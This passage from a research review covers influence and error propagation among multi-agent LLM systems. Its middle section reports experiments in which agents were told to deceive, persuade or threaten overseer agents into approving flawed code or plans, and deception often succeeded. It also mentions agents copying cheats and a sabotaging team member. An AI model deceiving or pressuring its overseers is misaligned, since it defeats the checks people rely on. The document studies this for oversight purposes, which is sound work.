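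Much of the influence came from explanations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b wrote 23 words per explanation on average, and Llama 70B wrote 7. When the researchers swapped the two models' answers, so that each saw its own answer presented as the peer's, both still leaned toward the gpt-oss-20b answer. Batra and colleagues showed a Qwen model either its peers' answers without the reasoning or the reasoning without the answers, and the reasoning accounted for 69% of the combined effect. A log that keeps only each agent's answer would therefore omit most of what influenced the other agents.

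### Coupling gain

Agents often exchange prices, estimates or degrees of confidence, and with these they can move part of the way toward each other. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, measures how far. An agent with an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 sees a neighbour's opinion and updates its own. The experimenter changes only the neighbour's number, repeats this for a range of values, and fits a straight line to the results:

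updated opinion ≈ constant + γ × neighbour's opinion

The slope γ is the coupling gain. It corresponds to susceptibility in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a classical account of how opinions settle in a network. An agent with a gain of 0 ignores its neighbour, and one with a gain of 1 adopts the neighbour's opinion completely. With a gain of 0.25, raising the neighbour's number from 40 to 80 raises the agent's by 10.

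Yang found gains of 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.18 for GPT-5.5, 0.25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.28 for Qwen3.7-Max and 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The gain changed little when the prompt was reworded or when the number was presented as an impersonal figure rather than a neighbour's, so it seems to reflect how a model uses evidence in general. None of the five models moved away from a hostile neighbour. This fits the suspicion that some of the backfires in the judge-and-peer experiment were judges repeating themselves, though the two experiments also used different models and tasks.

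The same work offers a test of whether agents that end in agreement moved one another or only returned to their shared model's own view. The experimenter starts groups from different average opinions and checks where they finish:

final average = (1 − κ) × starting average + κ × the model's own view

If κ is 0, the final average depends entirely on where the group started, and the consensus is social. If κ is 1, the consensus is an artefact of the model, because every group finishes at the model's own view wherever it started. On debatable subjects such as remote work and nuclear power, agents from all four models given this test averaged their views. On the claim that the Earth is flat, groups of Claude agents fell from an average of 48 to almost exactly 2, the answer the model gives when asked alone.

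Since 2 is close to the bottom of the scale, the scale itself might have affected that result, so Yang also asked what percentage of the Earth's surface is water. Qwen groups finished near the correct 71 whether they had started at 15 or at 90. DeepSeek and Gemini groups averaged their members' answers, so a group that started near 15 stayed near 15. The model-driven consensus was correct here, despite being called an "artefact", and the social consensus was wrong.

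### Agents told to persuade, deceive or threaten

The agents in these experiments had no stake in whether anyone agreed with them. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave one agent a goal and told it to steer another agent toward that goal by a particular method. They define persuasion as influence through information, arguments or framing, deception as influence through false beliefs, and coercion as influence through threatening and imposing costs.

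In three of their five settings, an agent asks an overseer agent to approve something the rules give grounds to reject: a plan for handling personal data, code with a security flaw, or a research report that must match a plan registered in advance. In the fourth, two assistants negotiate a meeting time. In the fifth, two research agents share a forum, and one tries to draw the other into an unproductive line of work. For each setting, the researchers also ran a baseline without telling the agent to exert undue influence. In the approval settings, they ran each combination of models and scenario 100 times with that instruction and 100 times without it.

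The table shows how much the approval rate rose above the baseline, in percentage points, averaged over the three approval settings. The last column covers only runs in which the agent tried the assigned method and followed its other instructions.

| Method | Effect of giving the instruction | Effect when the agent followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | +31.2 | +35.5 |
| Persuasion | +18.9 | +17.7 |
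| Coercion | +5.7 | +15.0 |

The gap for coercion arises largely because Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 95% of the runs where it was supposed to coerce. The last column also has a weakness, because runs in which an agent is willing to threaten may differ in other ways from those in which it isn't. Smith and colleagues estimated the effect of attempted coercion in a way meant to avoid this problem and got a lower figure, 6 to 10 points.

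Some of the increase in approvals probably came from persistence. Baseline runs ended with the overseer agent's first decision, while an agent with an influence instruction could keep arguing after a rejection, sending up to four messages in total. The persuasion result also doesn't reflect honest argument alone. Although the instructions forbade fabrication, 57% of the persuasion runs contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% of baseline runs.

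Threats seem to have achieved little by themselves. When overseer agents rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time. When they approved one, they never gave the threat as a reason. Kimi K2.6 made threats in 98% of its coercion runs and won approval about as often as Claude Opus 4.6, which almost never made threats. False claims were more dangerous because the overseer agents often accepted them. A filter for hostile language would miss such claims, which were the most effective method in the study.

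Pressure could also hurt the agent that used it. In the scheduling negotiations, agents told to persuade got their preferred time in 36% of runs, up from 3% at baseline, but another 35% ended with no meeting. Deceivers got their preferred time in 70% of runs, and only 13% ended without a meeting. On the research forum, persuasion raised the share of runs in which the other agent changed direction by 21 points on average. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was on both sides, the increase was more than 62 points.

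### From pairs to large systems

A score measured on a pair of agents can rank models in the wrong order for a group. Yang let groups of six agents discuss a question in ordinary prose. The DeepSeek agents stayed far apart even though DeepSeek had the highest pairwise gain, and so did the Gemini and Qwen agents. Claude and GPT-5.5 had the lowest pairwise gains, but their groups ended within a few points of agreement. A different test, which measured how far one agent moved when it read prose from a whole group that disagreed with it, did predict these outcomes. Across 16 models, the more an agent moved in that test, the closer together its group finished (a correlation of −0.70 between movement and final spread).

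The length of the interaction matters too. Laustsen and colleagues found that when a small and a large model from the same family disagreed, size gave no systematic advantage. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that the strongest model had a clear advantage in populations of 24 agents, split equally among a strong, a medium and a weak model. In each step, one agent sends a meaningless five-letter label to another, which adds it to a memory of the last 20 labels it has received. Each agent's memory is initially filled with its model's label. In all seven model families tested, the population settled most often on the strongest model's label.

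The two results can both be right. Minegishi and colleagues attribute the advantage to stronger models more consistently repeating the majority label in their memory, which makes their output less sensitive to other agents' labels. The edge is small in any one step, but it can add up because a population could go through more than a thousand steps. Laustsen's judges heard only one argument, once, and a small model can write a good argument.

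Group size can reverse a preference. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated groups that had to settle on one of two words. For one pair of words, individual Llama agents preferred one, while groups of six or more tended toward the other. In general, larger groups had more predictable outcomes, but the size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Scaling up a score measured on two agents would not have revealed these thresholds.

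Results from single agents predict group behaviour better when they describe a whole pattern of response. Flint and colleagues based their simulations on each model's measured response to every possible memory, and the simulations closely matched runs with the actual models. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured how the chance that one agent picks an opinion depends on how many others hold it. From that curve they correctly predicted which groups would stay with an opinion that the agents' underlying model disfavours. Operators who want to predict a large system should therefore test its agents on the input they will actually get, such as majorities and repeated messages. Even then, results from agents choosing between two words may not carry over to agents writing software together for a week.

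Long exchanges also reduce what agreement is worth as evidence. If ρ is the correlation between three agents' chances of being right, their majority vote corrects errors about as well as

*n* = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent voters. Batra and colleagues calculated this for questions on which the agents had at first disagreed. After twelve rounds of debate, three agents were worth 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters. Three agents that reconsidered alone for twelve rounds were worth 1.70 to 2.10. So even copies that never communicated fell well short of three separate opinions, since they shared a model and faced the same questions, and communication removed nearly all the independence that was left.

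### How the strongest models respond

The models in the judge-and-peer experiment had at most 72 billion parameters, and the researchers ran them in compressed form. Vaid tested newer models, which differed greatly. Adding one accepted cheat to the shared file raised cheating from 44% to 96% in GPT-5.6 Luna and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 never copied one. That ranking may not hold elsewhere, since Hu and colleagues (2026), whose results Vaid discusses, found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

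Some stronger models are better at choosing whom to believe. Anthropic had an agent pick routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so it could notice contradictions. Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even when the scout lied often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. In another experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, and each agent held private facts that the group needed to find the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

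Low susceptibility would have helped an agent deal with the lying scout but hurt it in the group decision, where it had to let one colleague's fact outweigh everyone else's opinion. A single influence score can't distinguish an agent that listens to good evidence from one that believes anything. To tell them apart, a tester has to measure separately how an agent responds to true and false messages. The tester also has to keep the agents from noticing the test, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge they did little to control for this.

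## Attention routing: who is read and whose view counts

A pairwise influence score measures how much one agent can influence another that reads its output. In a large system, an agent reads only some of what the others write, and it gives some of what it reads more weight than the rest. Attention routing determines whose output each agent reads and how much weight it gives to each.

### Three things called attention

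People use "attention" for three different things, and evidence about one of them can be misleading about the others.

Attention weights are numbers inside a transformer, the design behind most language models. For each token it processes, the model computes weights that set how much information it draws from each token so far. These weights add up to 1. Each layer has many units, called heads, that do this in parallel.

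An agent is exposed to another agent's output when that output enters its context window. Decision weight is how much the output affects what the agent then does. In the purchasing team, the capacity agent was exposed to notes from both the search agent and the vetting agent, but it based its judgement on the search agent's claim about large customers. The manager can see exposure in the log, and could measure decision weight by rerunning the capacity agent without each note in turn. She could see the model's attention weights only if she had access to its internals.

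Researchers have argued over whether attention weights explain a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights often did not match other measures of which words mattered, and that very different weights could lead to the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the second finding came from an experiment that set the weights independently of the parameters that normally compute them, so it was weak evidence about the weights a trained model would produce. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), which reviews the dispute, sums up Wiegreffe and Pinter's position as "an explanation, not the explanation".

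Later work found practical uses for the weights. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) presents a method that learns which heads' weights predict the effect of removing a piece of text. It matched the quality of methods that need far more computation. Attention weights can therefore stand in for decision weight if they are first calibrated against actual removals. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) trains simple classifiers on a model's attention patterns to flag untrustworthy messages between agents. The flag concerns the quality of the message, and an agent may still act on a flagged message.

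Some newer models also pass information along routes that have no attention weights. Batra and colleagues blocked all attention to the messages of peers that disagreed with an agent. This removed the messages' entire measured effect in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, but only 80% of it in Qwen3.5-9B. Only 8 of Qwen's 32 layers use ordinary attention. The other 24 carry earlier text forward in a running summary, which blocking attention leaves in place. An overseer who relied on attention weights would miss about a fifth of the influence in that model.

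### The same message under a different name

The weight an agent gives a text can change a great deal even when the agent reads the same material. Batra and colleagues swapped the authorship labels on an agent's previous answer and a disagreeing peer's answer. Labelling an answer as the agent's own multiplied the odds in favour of that answer by 2.1 in Qwen, 3.0 in Llama and 3.7 in Gemma. Moving an answer elsewhere in the prompt changed the odds by about 3% at most.

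They also described the peer's status (a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public) and its track record on similar questions. The table shows how much each change multiplied the odds that the agent would give the peer's answer rather than its own previous one.

| Change in the description | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a poor to a strong track record | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
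| From ordinary person to professor | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

In all three models, a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. The record was only a phrase in the prompt, so although trusting a record over a title seems sensible, an agent that can write its own description could give itself a good record. An operator who logs messages without their senders' names and descriptions also loses part of what influenced the agent that read them. The three models are small (8 to 10 billion parameters), so larger ones may respond differently.

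### How weights combine in a group

When agents read one another repeatedly, a view can reach agents that never saw its source. The Friedkin–Johnsen model, which dates from 1990, describes this process for human groups, and Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, apply it to language models. Each agent *i* has a view, such as the probability that a supplier is sound, and updates it every round:

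*b*ᵢ(*t*+1) = γᵢ*s*ᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)αᵢ*b*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − γᵢ)(1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*b*ⱼ(*t*)

- *b*ᵢ(*t*) is the agent's view after round *t*.
- *s*ᵢ is its starting view, before it has read anyone.
- γᵢ is its stubbornness, the share of every update that goes back to the starting view.
- αᵢ is its self-retention, the share of the remainder that stays with its current view.
- *w*ᵢⱼ is how much of its listening goes to agent *j*. These weights add up to 1 for each listener, and *w*ᵢⱼ is 0 if agent *i* never reads agent *j*.

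The views settle as long as every agent is at least slightly stubborn. To find where, put the stubbornness values on the diagonal of a matrix Γ, with zeros elsewhere. Put everything that an agent takes from current views into a second matrix *H*, with (1 − γᵢ)αᵢ on the diagonal and (1 − γᵢ)(1 − αᵢ)*w*ᵢⱼ in row *i* and column *j*. Once the views have stopped changing, final views = Γ × starting views + *H* × final views. Solving for the final views gives

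final views = *M* × starting views, with *M* = (*I* − *H*)⁻¹Γ

where *I* is the identity matrix. No entry of *M* is negative and each row adds up to 1, so every final view is a weighted average of the starting views. The inverse equals *I* + *H* + *H*² + *H*³ and so on, and each further power of *H* adds one more handoff from agent to agent.

Suppose that agents A, B and C are judging a supplier. A has a stubbornness of 0.8, B and C have 0.2, and none of them has any self-retention. A listens equally to B and C, B listens only to A, and C listens only to B. Their final views satisfy

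A's final view = 0.8 × A's start + 0.1 × B's final view + 0.1 × C's final view

B's final view = 0.2 × B's start + 0.8 × A's final view

C's final view = 0.2 × C's start + 0.8 × B's final view

Let *a* be the share of A's final view that comes from A's starting view. That starting view makes up 0.8*a* of B's final view and 0.64*a* of C's, so *a* = 0.8 + 0.08*a* + 0.064*a*, which gives *a* ≈ 0.93. The other shares are calculated the same way. Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

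| | From A's start | From B's start | From C's start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's final view | 93% | 4% | 2% |
| B's final view | 75% | 23% | 2% |
| C's final view | 60% | 19% | 21% |
| Group average | 76% | 15% | 9% |

If A starts 90% sure that the supplier is sound and B and C start at 30%, A finishes at 86%, B at 75% and C at 66%. C never reads A, and nothing in C's log comes from A, yet A's starting view carries 60% of the weight in C's conclusion.

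A's starting view has five times the weight of B's in the group average, even though B has two readers and A has only one, so counting readers would wrongly rank B as more influential. The difference comes from A's stubbornness. If it were 0.2, like the others', A's share of the average would fall to 38%, slightly below B's 40%.

The model leaves out anything new that comes up in a discussion, although real agents sometimes find a fact or an argument that none of them had at the start. Its final views always lie between the lowest and highest starting views.

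### Weights that change with the question

Bause and colleagues found that the weights vary from one question to the next, so measuring them once would not be enough for an overseer. Groups of five agents, all reading one another, discussed multiple-choice questions for five rounds and reported a probability for each answer. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 Mini or on one of two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 72 billion parameters. The questions were 300 from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, 300 from BBQ, a test for social bias, and 100 from CommonsenseQA. In some runs all five agents had the same prompt, and in others each had its own role, field of expertise or writing style.

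The model reproduced the agents' probabilities with an average squared error of 0.002, so it was typically off by four or five percentage points. The fit is close, but the researchers fitted the model separately to each question. With five agents, the model has 25 adjustable numbers. A five-round discussion of a BBQ question, which has three possible answers, provides at most about 50 independent numbers to fit them to, so some of the variation between questions could be noise. The groups also nearly always ended in agreement, which the model predicts only in special cases, such as when stubbornness is close to zero.

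The weights followed a pattern that noise alone wouldn't produce. A few agents usually dominated each discussion, and they tended to be the ones that started out more confident than the rest. Bause and colleagues measure confidence by how concentrated an agent's starting probabilities are, on a scale from 0 for an even spread to 1 for certainty. With four possible answers, an agent that puts 85% on one answer and 5% on each of the others scores 0.58, while an agent that puts 40% on one and 20% on each of the others scores 0.04. Relative confidence is an agent's score divided by that of the second most confident agent in the group.

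A statistical model that used confidence, relative confidence, agreement with the group and a few other variables correctly predicted 90% of the time whether a given agent would be the most influential in its group. This is a modest improvement over always guessing "no", which would be right 80% of the time in a group of five. The same variables accounted for about 70% of the variation in how much influence agents had. Confident agents held on to their views more, and the stubborn agents were the most influential, as in the case of A, B and C.

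Bause and colleagues compare such a group to a mixture of experts, a design in which a router decides for each input which component to rely on. Nobody builds the router here, because it arises from how the agents respond to each other. They prove that it beats a fixed average, as measured by squared error, if, on average over the questions,

Σⱼ (ψⱼ − πⱼ)*r*ⱼ > *D*(ψ) − *D*(π)

Here ψⱼ is agent *j*'s weight in the fixed average (one fifth for each of five agents in a plain average), πⱼ is its weight in the discussion, and *r*ⱼ is its expected squared error given everyone's starting views. *D* is the spread of the starting views, measured as their weighted mean squared distance from their weighted average. The left side is the gain from shifting weight to agents that are more likely to be right. The right side is the accuracy lost by averaging less, since different agents' errors partly cancel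 when averaged.

In an invented example, one agent gives a 90% chance that the answer to a question is yes, and two others give 40%. The plain average is 57%. If the group adopts the confident agent's 90% instead, its expected squared error is smaller only if yes is correct in more than 73% of such cases. If yes is correct in 70% of them, the confident agent's estimate is closer to the true rate than the other two, but the group should still average.

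On MMLU-Pro, discussion beat the plain average of the starting views in all 12 combinations of model and prompt type, by 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points. On CommonsenseQA, it did so in only 5 of 12. The extra rounds of reasoning may account for part of the gain, since the average used views from before the discussion.

### When the group knows who the expert is

An agent's confidence is only a stand-in for its knowledge, but telling a team which agent knew most did not measurably help in one task from *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026). Teams of four agents talked for four rounds and then voted. They ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a fire on a yacht, and their error was the total distance from the US Coast Guard's ranking. One agent in each team, the expert, had the Coast Guard's reasoning. When teams weren't told which agent was the expert, their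 errors were 56% larger than the expert's alone. When they were told, their errors were 59% larger. The difference between the two figures is well within the margin of error.

The transcripts suggest that this happens because non-experts seek a compromise with the expert. In a similar task about a crash on the moon, the expert explained why a portable heater was not very useful, and a colleague proposed moving it to eighth place as a compromise. The more often non-experts proposed compromises in that task, the further the team fell behind its expert (a correlation of 0.55). Larger teams also did worse.

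These tasks used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which were already old models. Naming the expert helped more on benchmarks with stronger models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, teams answered 28% of questions correctly, and 36% when told which member was best suited to each question. The best single model scored 29%, and a team that always relied on the right member would have scored 47.5%.

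The form of the answer may explain much of the difference between this tendency to compromise and Bause and colleagues' finding that a few confident agents dominate. A group ranking items can place a heater halfway between two proposed positions, but a multiple-choice test has no answer halfway between B and C. An overseer therefore shouldn't assume that weights measured on one kind of decision will apply to another.

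Compromise also offers some protection against sabotage. When Pappu and colleagues gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, results hardly suffered. A group that readily defers to whoever seems most certain would benefit more from a real expert, but a confident saboteur could also steer it more easily.

### Learned routing in games

In some systems, an overseer could seemingly read influence directly from the routing. *MA-WAM* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for teams of agents in simulated games and robot-control tasks. The agents are trained controllers that choose movements and attacks and do not use language. At each step, the planner predicts the outcomes of several joint plans and carries out the first move of the best one. The prediction network learns how much information to route from each agent when predicting what another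 will observe next.

To measure influence, the researchers changed one agent's action, kept everything else the same, and recorded how much the network's prediction for each agent changed. The size of these changes correlated with the strength of the routing, at 0.964 in a game of tag and 0.926 in a combat game based on StarCraft.

These correlations are very high, but there are several reasons not to expect them from language-model agents. Routing and influence were both measured in the same network. Routing is part of how the network makes its predictions, and influence is a change in those predictions, so the two should be closely related. The researchers didn't check in these tests whether the agents in the game affected one another to the same degree. The game of tag had only three agents, which gives at most nine pairs of numbers to correlate. The two games were also illustrations chosen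 from 30 settings.

Routing between language-model agents usually determines only which messages an agent sees, not which ones influence it. A coordinator may forward a hundred messages to an agent that changes its plan because of one sentence in one of them. The number and length of the messages are little help in predicting which sentence that will be. To measure influence, an operator would have to rerun the agents themselves rather than a model that predicts their behavior.

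### Who gets read on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is an example of attention routing that no one designed. Agents post, comment and vote there, and researchers can see who comments on whom.

Comments are very unevenly distributed. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that a tenth of the agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. *MoltGraph* (2026), which covers 30 days and 11,874 agents, finds that the top 1% accounted for 29% of engagement. The top 1% share was 46% on a measure of how often an agent lies on the shortest path between two others. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) finds a similar pattern and concludes that a "concentrated elite core" drives what happens on the platform.

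Accounts that write a lot don't get a matching share of the responses. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.84 for activity, where 0 means all agents are equally active and 1 means a single agent does everything. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) ranked agents by how actively they commented on others' posts and by how well they attracted comments, and no agent was in the top 20 of both rankings. In data from *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), the two busiest commenters wrote about 18% of the 1.8 million comments. Both ranked among the ten most commented-on accounts, but each received fewer than two comments for every hundred it wrote. An overseer who judged accounts by how much they write could therefore greatly overestimate how much others respond to them.

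Li and colleagues found that the most prominent agents changed from day to day, with no lasting leaders. They built a separate network for each day from the platform's launch to 8 February 2026 and ranked the agents by PageRank, which gives an agent a high score if other high-scoring agents comment on it. The programme blurb for their May 2026 conference talk reports "influence persistence", which the paper's results contradict.

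The turnover is stronger evidence than the paper's other measures. Li and colleagues also report that the top ten agents' share of PageRank fell sharply after the first few days. But the network grew from 19 agents on the first day to more than 23,000 a week later, so the share of any ten agents would have fallen even if inequality had stayed the same. A small percentage of agents may therefore still have attracted much of the attention each day. The data also cover less than two weeks, so lasting leaders may have emerged later.

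The researchers also asked the agents directly, publishing 45 posts that requested recommendations of influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received comments that pointed to real accounts or posts. The agents didn't seem to have a shared sense of who or what was important.

All these networks record exposure only when it leads to a comment. PageRank adds information about who comments on whom, but it doesn't measure stubbornness or decision weight. With its usual settings, it would rank B slightly above A in the three-agent case, although A's starting view dominated the outcome. *Agents in the Wild*, another study of the platform, calls interaction there "structurally hollow" and reports that only 4.1% of it was reciprocal. But influence can be strong even when attention is one-way, as with a newspaper and its readers.

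Li and colleagues came closer to measuring influence itself. Each time an agent commented on a post, they compared that post with the agent's own posts from before and after the comment. On average, the later posts were no more similar to it than the earlier ones, and the result was about the same when they used random posts from the same day instead. The agents evidently responded to one another, but this didn't measurably change their writing. However, the test covered only the topics and wording of later posts, so it would miss an agent that read a post recommending some software and then installed it.

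## Decision propagation: tracing a choice or an error through the system

Decision propagation is the spread of one agent's choice through the later choices of other agents. When an agent reads a Moltbook post recommending some software, information has spread. If the agent installs the software because of the post, and other agents build on that choice, a decision has spread too. If the software turns out to be malicious, responsibility may lie elsewhere, with an agent that was supposed to check it but never did, or with the person who assigned no agent to check it.

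### What a log of calls leaves out

Many operators log which agent called which. For the purchasing team, that log could be empty even though the false claim about Northgate reached the pricing and capacity agents, because the five agents communicated through a shared notes file and never had to call one another. If the approval agent had called the vetting agent directly, the log would show the call, but not what the reply contained, whether it changed the decision, or whether checking the firm's age was the vetting agent's job.

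OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for recording what software does, goes further in its conventions for AI agents. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a name, a start and end time, and usually a pointer to the parent span that started it. The conventions define spans for invoking an agent, calling a model and running a tool, with fields such as the agent's name, the model and the number of tokens. Recording the text of messages and the arguments and results of tool calls is optional, partly because they can contain private data.

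An operator who leaves the text out can see the structure of a run but can't trace information through it. With the text included, a manager could search for "two large bicycle makers" and find every agent that read or repeated the phrase, though she might miss a paraphrase. The parent pointers still wouldn't connect the agent that wrote the note to the agents that opened it, since neither started the other. Developers can add links between such spans, but their software first has to keep track of which agent wrote what. No span records what an agent would have done without the note.

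### Reading the trace

The easiest way to trace an error is to have a person or a model read the log and name the step where things went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) turns this task into a benchmark called Who&When, with failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. In each log, experts marked the decisive error, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They also marked the agent that made it. Automated judges reached at best 53.5% accuracy in naming the agent and only 14.2% in naming the step, and some methods did worse than guessing.

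Step accuracy matters more than agent accuracy for repairs. An agent often acts many times in one run, so a judge can name the right agent but the wrong step, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out.

Later methods have improved on the 14%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists a step accuracy of 36.2% for CDC-MAS, a method from late 2025. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best recent figures. Its program learns from labelled failures which words and fragments of words distinguish the faulty step from the others in the same log. It then scores each step of a new log and picks the one with the highest score. The table shows how often it picked the faulty step.

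| Benchmark | Failures | Origin of the errors | Average steps to choose from | Random choice | RecordRoute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro | 6,257 | Inserted by researchers | 6 | 31% | 88% |
| TraceElephant | 218 | Natural | 27 | 9% | 27% |
| Part of Who&When | 126 | Natural | 9 | 12% | 37% |

Overseers mostly face natural errors, so the lower figures are the relevant ones. The program still found 87% of the inserted errors when the researchers masked the content words, which suggests that it relies partly on how inserted errors are written. On agent frameworks missing from its training data, its average accuracy fell sharply to 55%, and when every failure counted equally, it did no better than a rule that always names the last step. It may be more useful for making a shortlist, since its top three choices included the faulty step in 78% of the natural Who&When failures. Duan and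 colleagues compared it with fairly small open models, so their results don't show how well the strongest current models find the faulty step in a trace.

Some failures have no decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that replay could confirm a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Across benchmarks, the share ranged from 0% to 87.4%. Where the share is low, annotators nearly always marked the step where the agent gave up, so a judge can score well just by naming the last step.

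Whether an error is decisive also depends, by definition, on what would have happened if someone had corrected it, which a reader of the log can only imagine. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that a reader can't tell from a finished transcript whether an event caused a failure or merely accompanied it. They say that anyone who blames a failure on an earlier event should rerun the agent with that event changed, or use a method validated by such reruns.

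### Blocking one route

The simplest change is to block one agent's messages to another and run the system again, since nobody has to work out what the messages should have said. Li, He and colleagues (2026) did this in *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, using small teams of agents that answered maths, knowledge and programming questions. For each route between agents, they ran the team five times with the route open and five times with it blocked, and compared the average scores. They also gave some weight to whether blocking made the final answers less consistent. They then trained a small neural network on the results to predict which routes and agents a new team needs without further trials.

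In one set of teams, removing about a quarter of the communication routes and a fifth of the agents raised average accuracy from 89.6% to 90.7% and cut the number of tokens by a quarter. Removing three quarters of the routes but keeping every agent left accuracy at 90.1%. Most of the communication in these teams evidently did little to improve accuracy. But a single agent told to reason step by step already scored 88.4%, so the teams were gaining little from communication in the first place. Removing routes could do far more harm in a team whose members hold different facts.

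Five runs with a route open and five with it blocked are enough to find the useful routes on average, but not to judge a particular one. If a team answers a question correctly in 80% of runs and the route makes no difference, then about a third of the time the open runs will contain more correct answers than the blocked runs by chance alone. Li and colleagues count negative differences as zero, so errors in one direction don't cancel errors in the other.

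The method also takes ten runs of the whole system per route. Testing every route among 300 agents that can all message one another would take 897,000 runs for a single question. The method is practical only if an overseer first reads the trace and chooses a few routes to test. The result shows whether a route mattered on that task while all the others stayed open, but not which message or sentence mattered.

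### Repairing one step

An overseer can learn more by correcting a step and letting the run continue from there. This takes more effort, because someone has to write the correction and restore the system to its state just before the step.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) used this to test how well 13 recent models diagnose failures. They collected 62 failed runs in which smaller models, working alone, issued refunds, handled product recalls and corrected stock in a simulated back office. Each diagnosing model read a failed run and proposed a different action at one step. The researchers restored the state before that step, checked that every observation matched the record exactly, substituted the proposed action, and let the original agent continue five times. They also replayed the agent's own action at that step five times and subtracted its success rate from the correction's.

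This subtraction matters because replaying the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step, with no correction, still led to success 27.7% of the time. After the subtraction, the best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 percentage points and the weakest by 32. With only 62 failures, none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

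In one of the runs, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and sent an incomplete email. Changing either of two steps made the agent more likely to succeed. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, after which the agent succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one of five with the original email. Two others had the agent look up a particular order at step 34, after which it succeeded in three of five, compared with none when that step was unchanged. One model made a plausible correction to a refund at step 42, but the agent then failed all five times, compared with two of five when that step was unchanged.

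Agreement between judges is also a poor substitute for a replay. GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models in 87% of cases, more often than any other model, but ranked eighth at repairing the failures.

*CausalFlow* (2026) describes a similar method that found a working repair for 42.7% of failed runs, across more than 3,000 problems. Canale and Soulis note that earlier replay methods, including this one, didn't subtract the success rate of an unrepaired replay. Some of those runs might therefore have succeeded on a second attempt without the repair.

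These methods look for one correction that rescues a run. Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, instead ask how errors lead to other errors. They worked with two collections of failed runs, TRAIL (148 traces) and MAST (393 traces), in which each trace can contain several labelled errors. Their method has four steps:

1. Find pairs of error types, A and B, where A usually comes before B and B is more common in traces that contain A. After pruning, 13 pairs remained for TRAIL and 23 for MAST.
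2. Take the traces in which A came before B, and have a language model rewrite the step containing A so that the error is gone.
3. Continue the run from there, but keep every tool result as it was in the original.
4. Have one model judge confirm that A is gone, and another check whether B still occurs.

The estimated effect of error A on error B is the share of runs in which B disappears, among those where A was successfully repaired. In TRAIL, repairing formatting errors reduced later failures to handle context. In MAST, repairing actions that didn't match the agent's reasoning reduced how often the agent stopped too early.

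Fixing the tool results rules out the possibility that B vanished because a website returned something different. It also hides part of the effect. If a repaired note led the capacity agent to look Northgate up in a company register, the method would have no new result to give it and would miss any effect of that lookup.

A bigger weakness is that Hou and colleagues compare each repaired run with the original rather than with a replay that left A unrepaired. They chose only traces that contained B, so the estimate can never be negative, and any run in which B disappears by chance counts as evidence that A caused B. The 27.7% spontaneous success in the back-office replays suggests that this bias could be large. Errors by the two model judges add noise.

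Hou and colleagues also gave a map of these links to models looking for errors in traces. On one part of TRAIL, the map raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for identifying error types from 34 to 42 out of 100, but its accuracy in naming both the type and the place of an error rose only from 13.7% to 15.3%. The map included correlations that no replay had confirmed, and it worked better for four of five open models than a map of confirmed links alone. A correlation can help a model guess which errors are present even when it doesn't show what to repair. Even a confirmed link describes types of error in general, so an overseer can't conclude from it that a particular formatting error caused a particular failure.

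### Two agents with the same wrong figure

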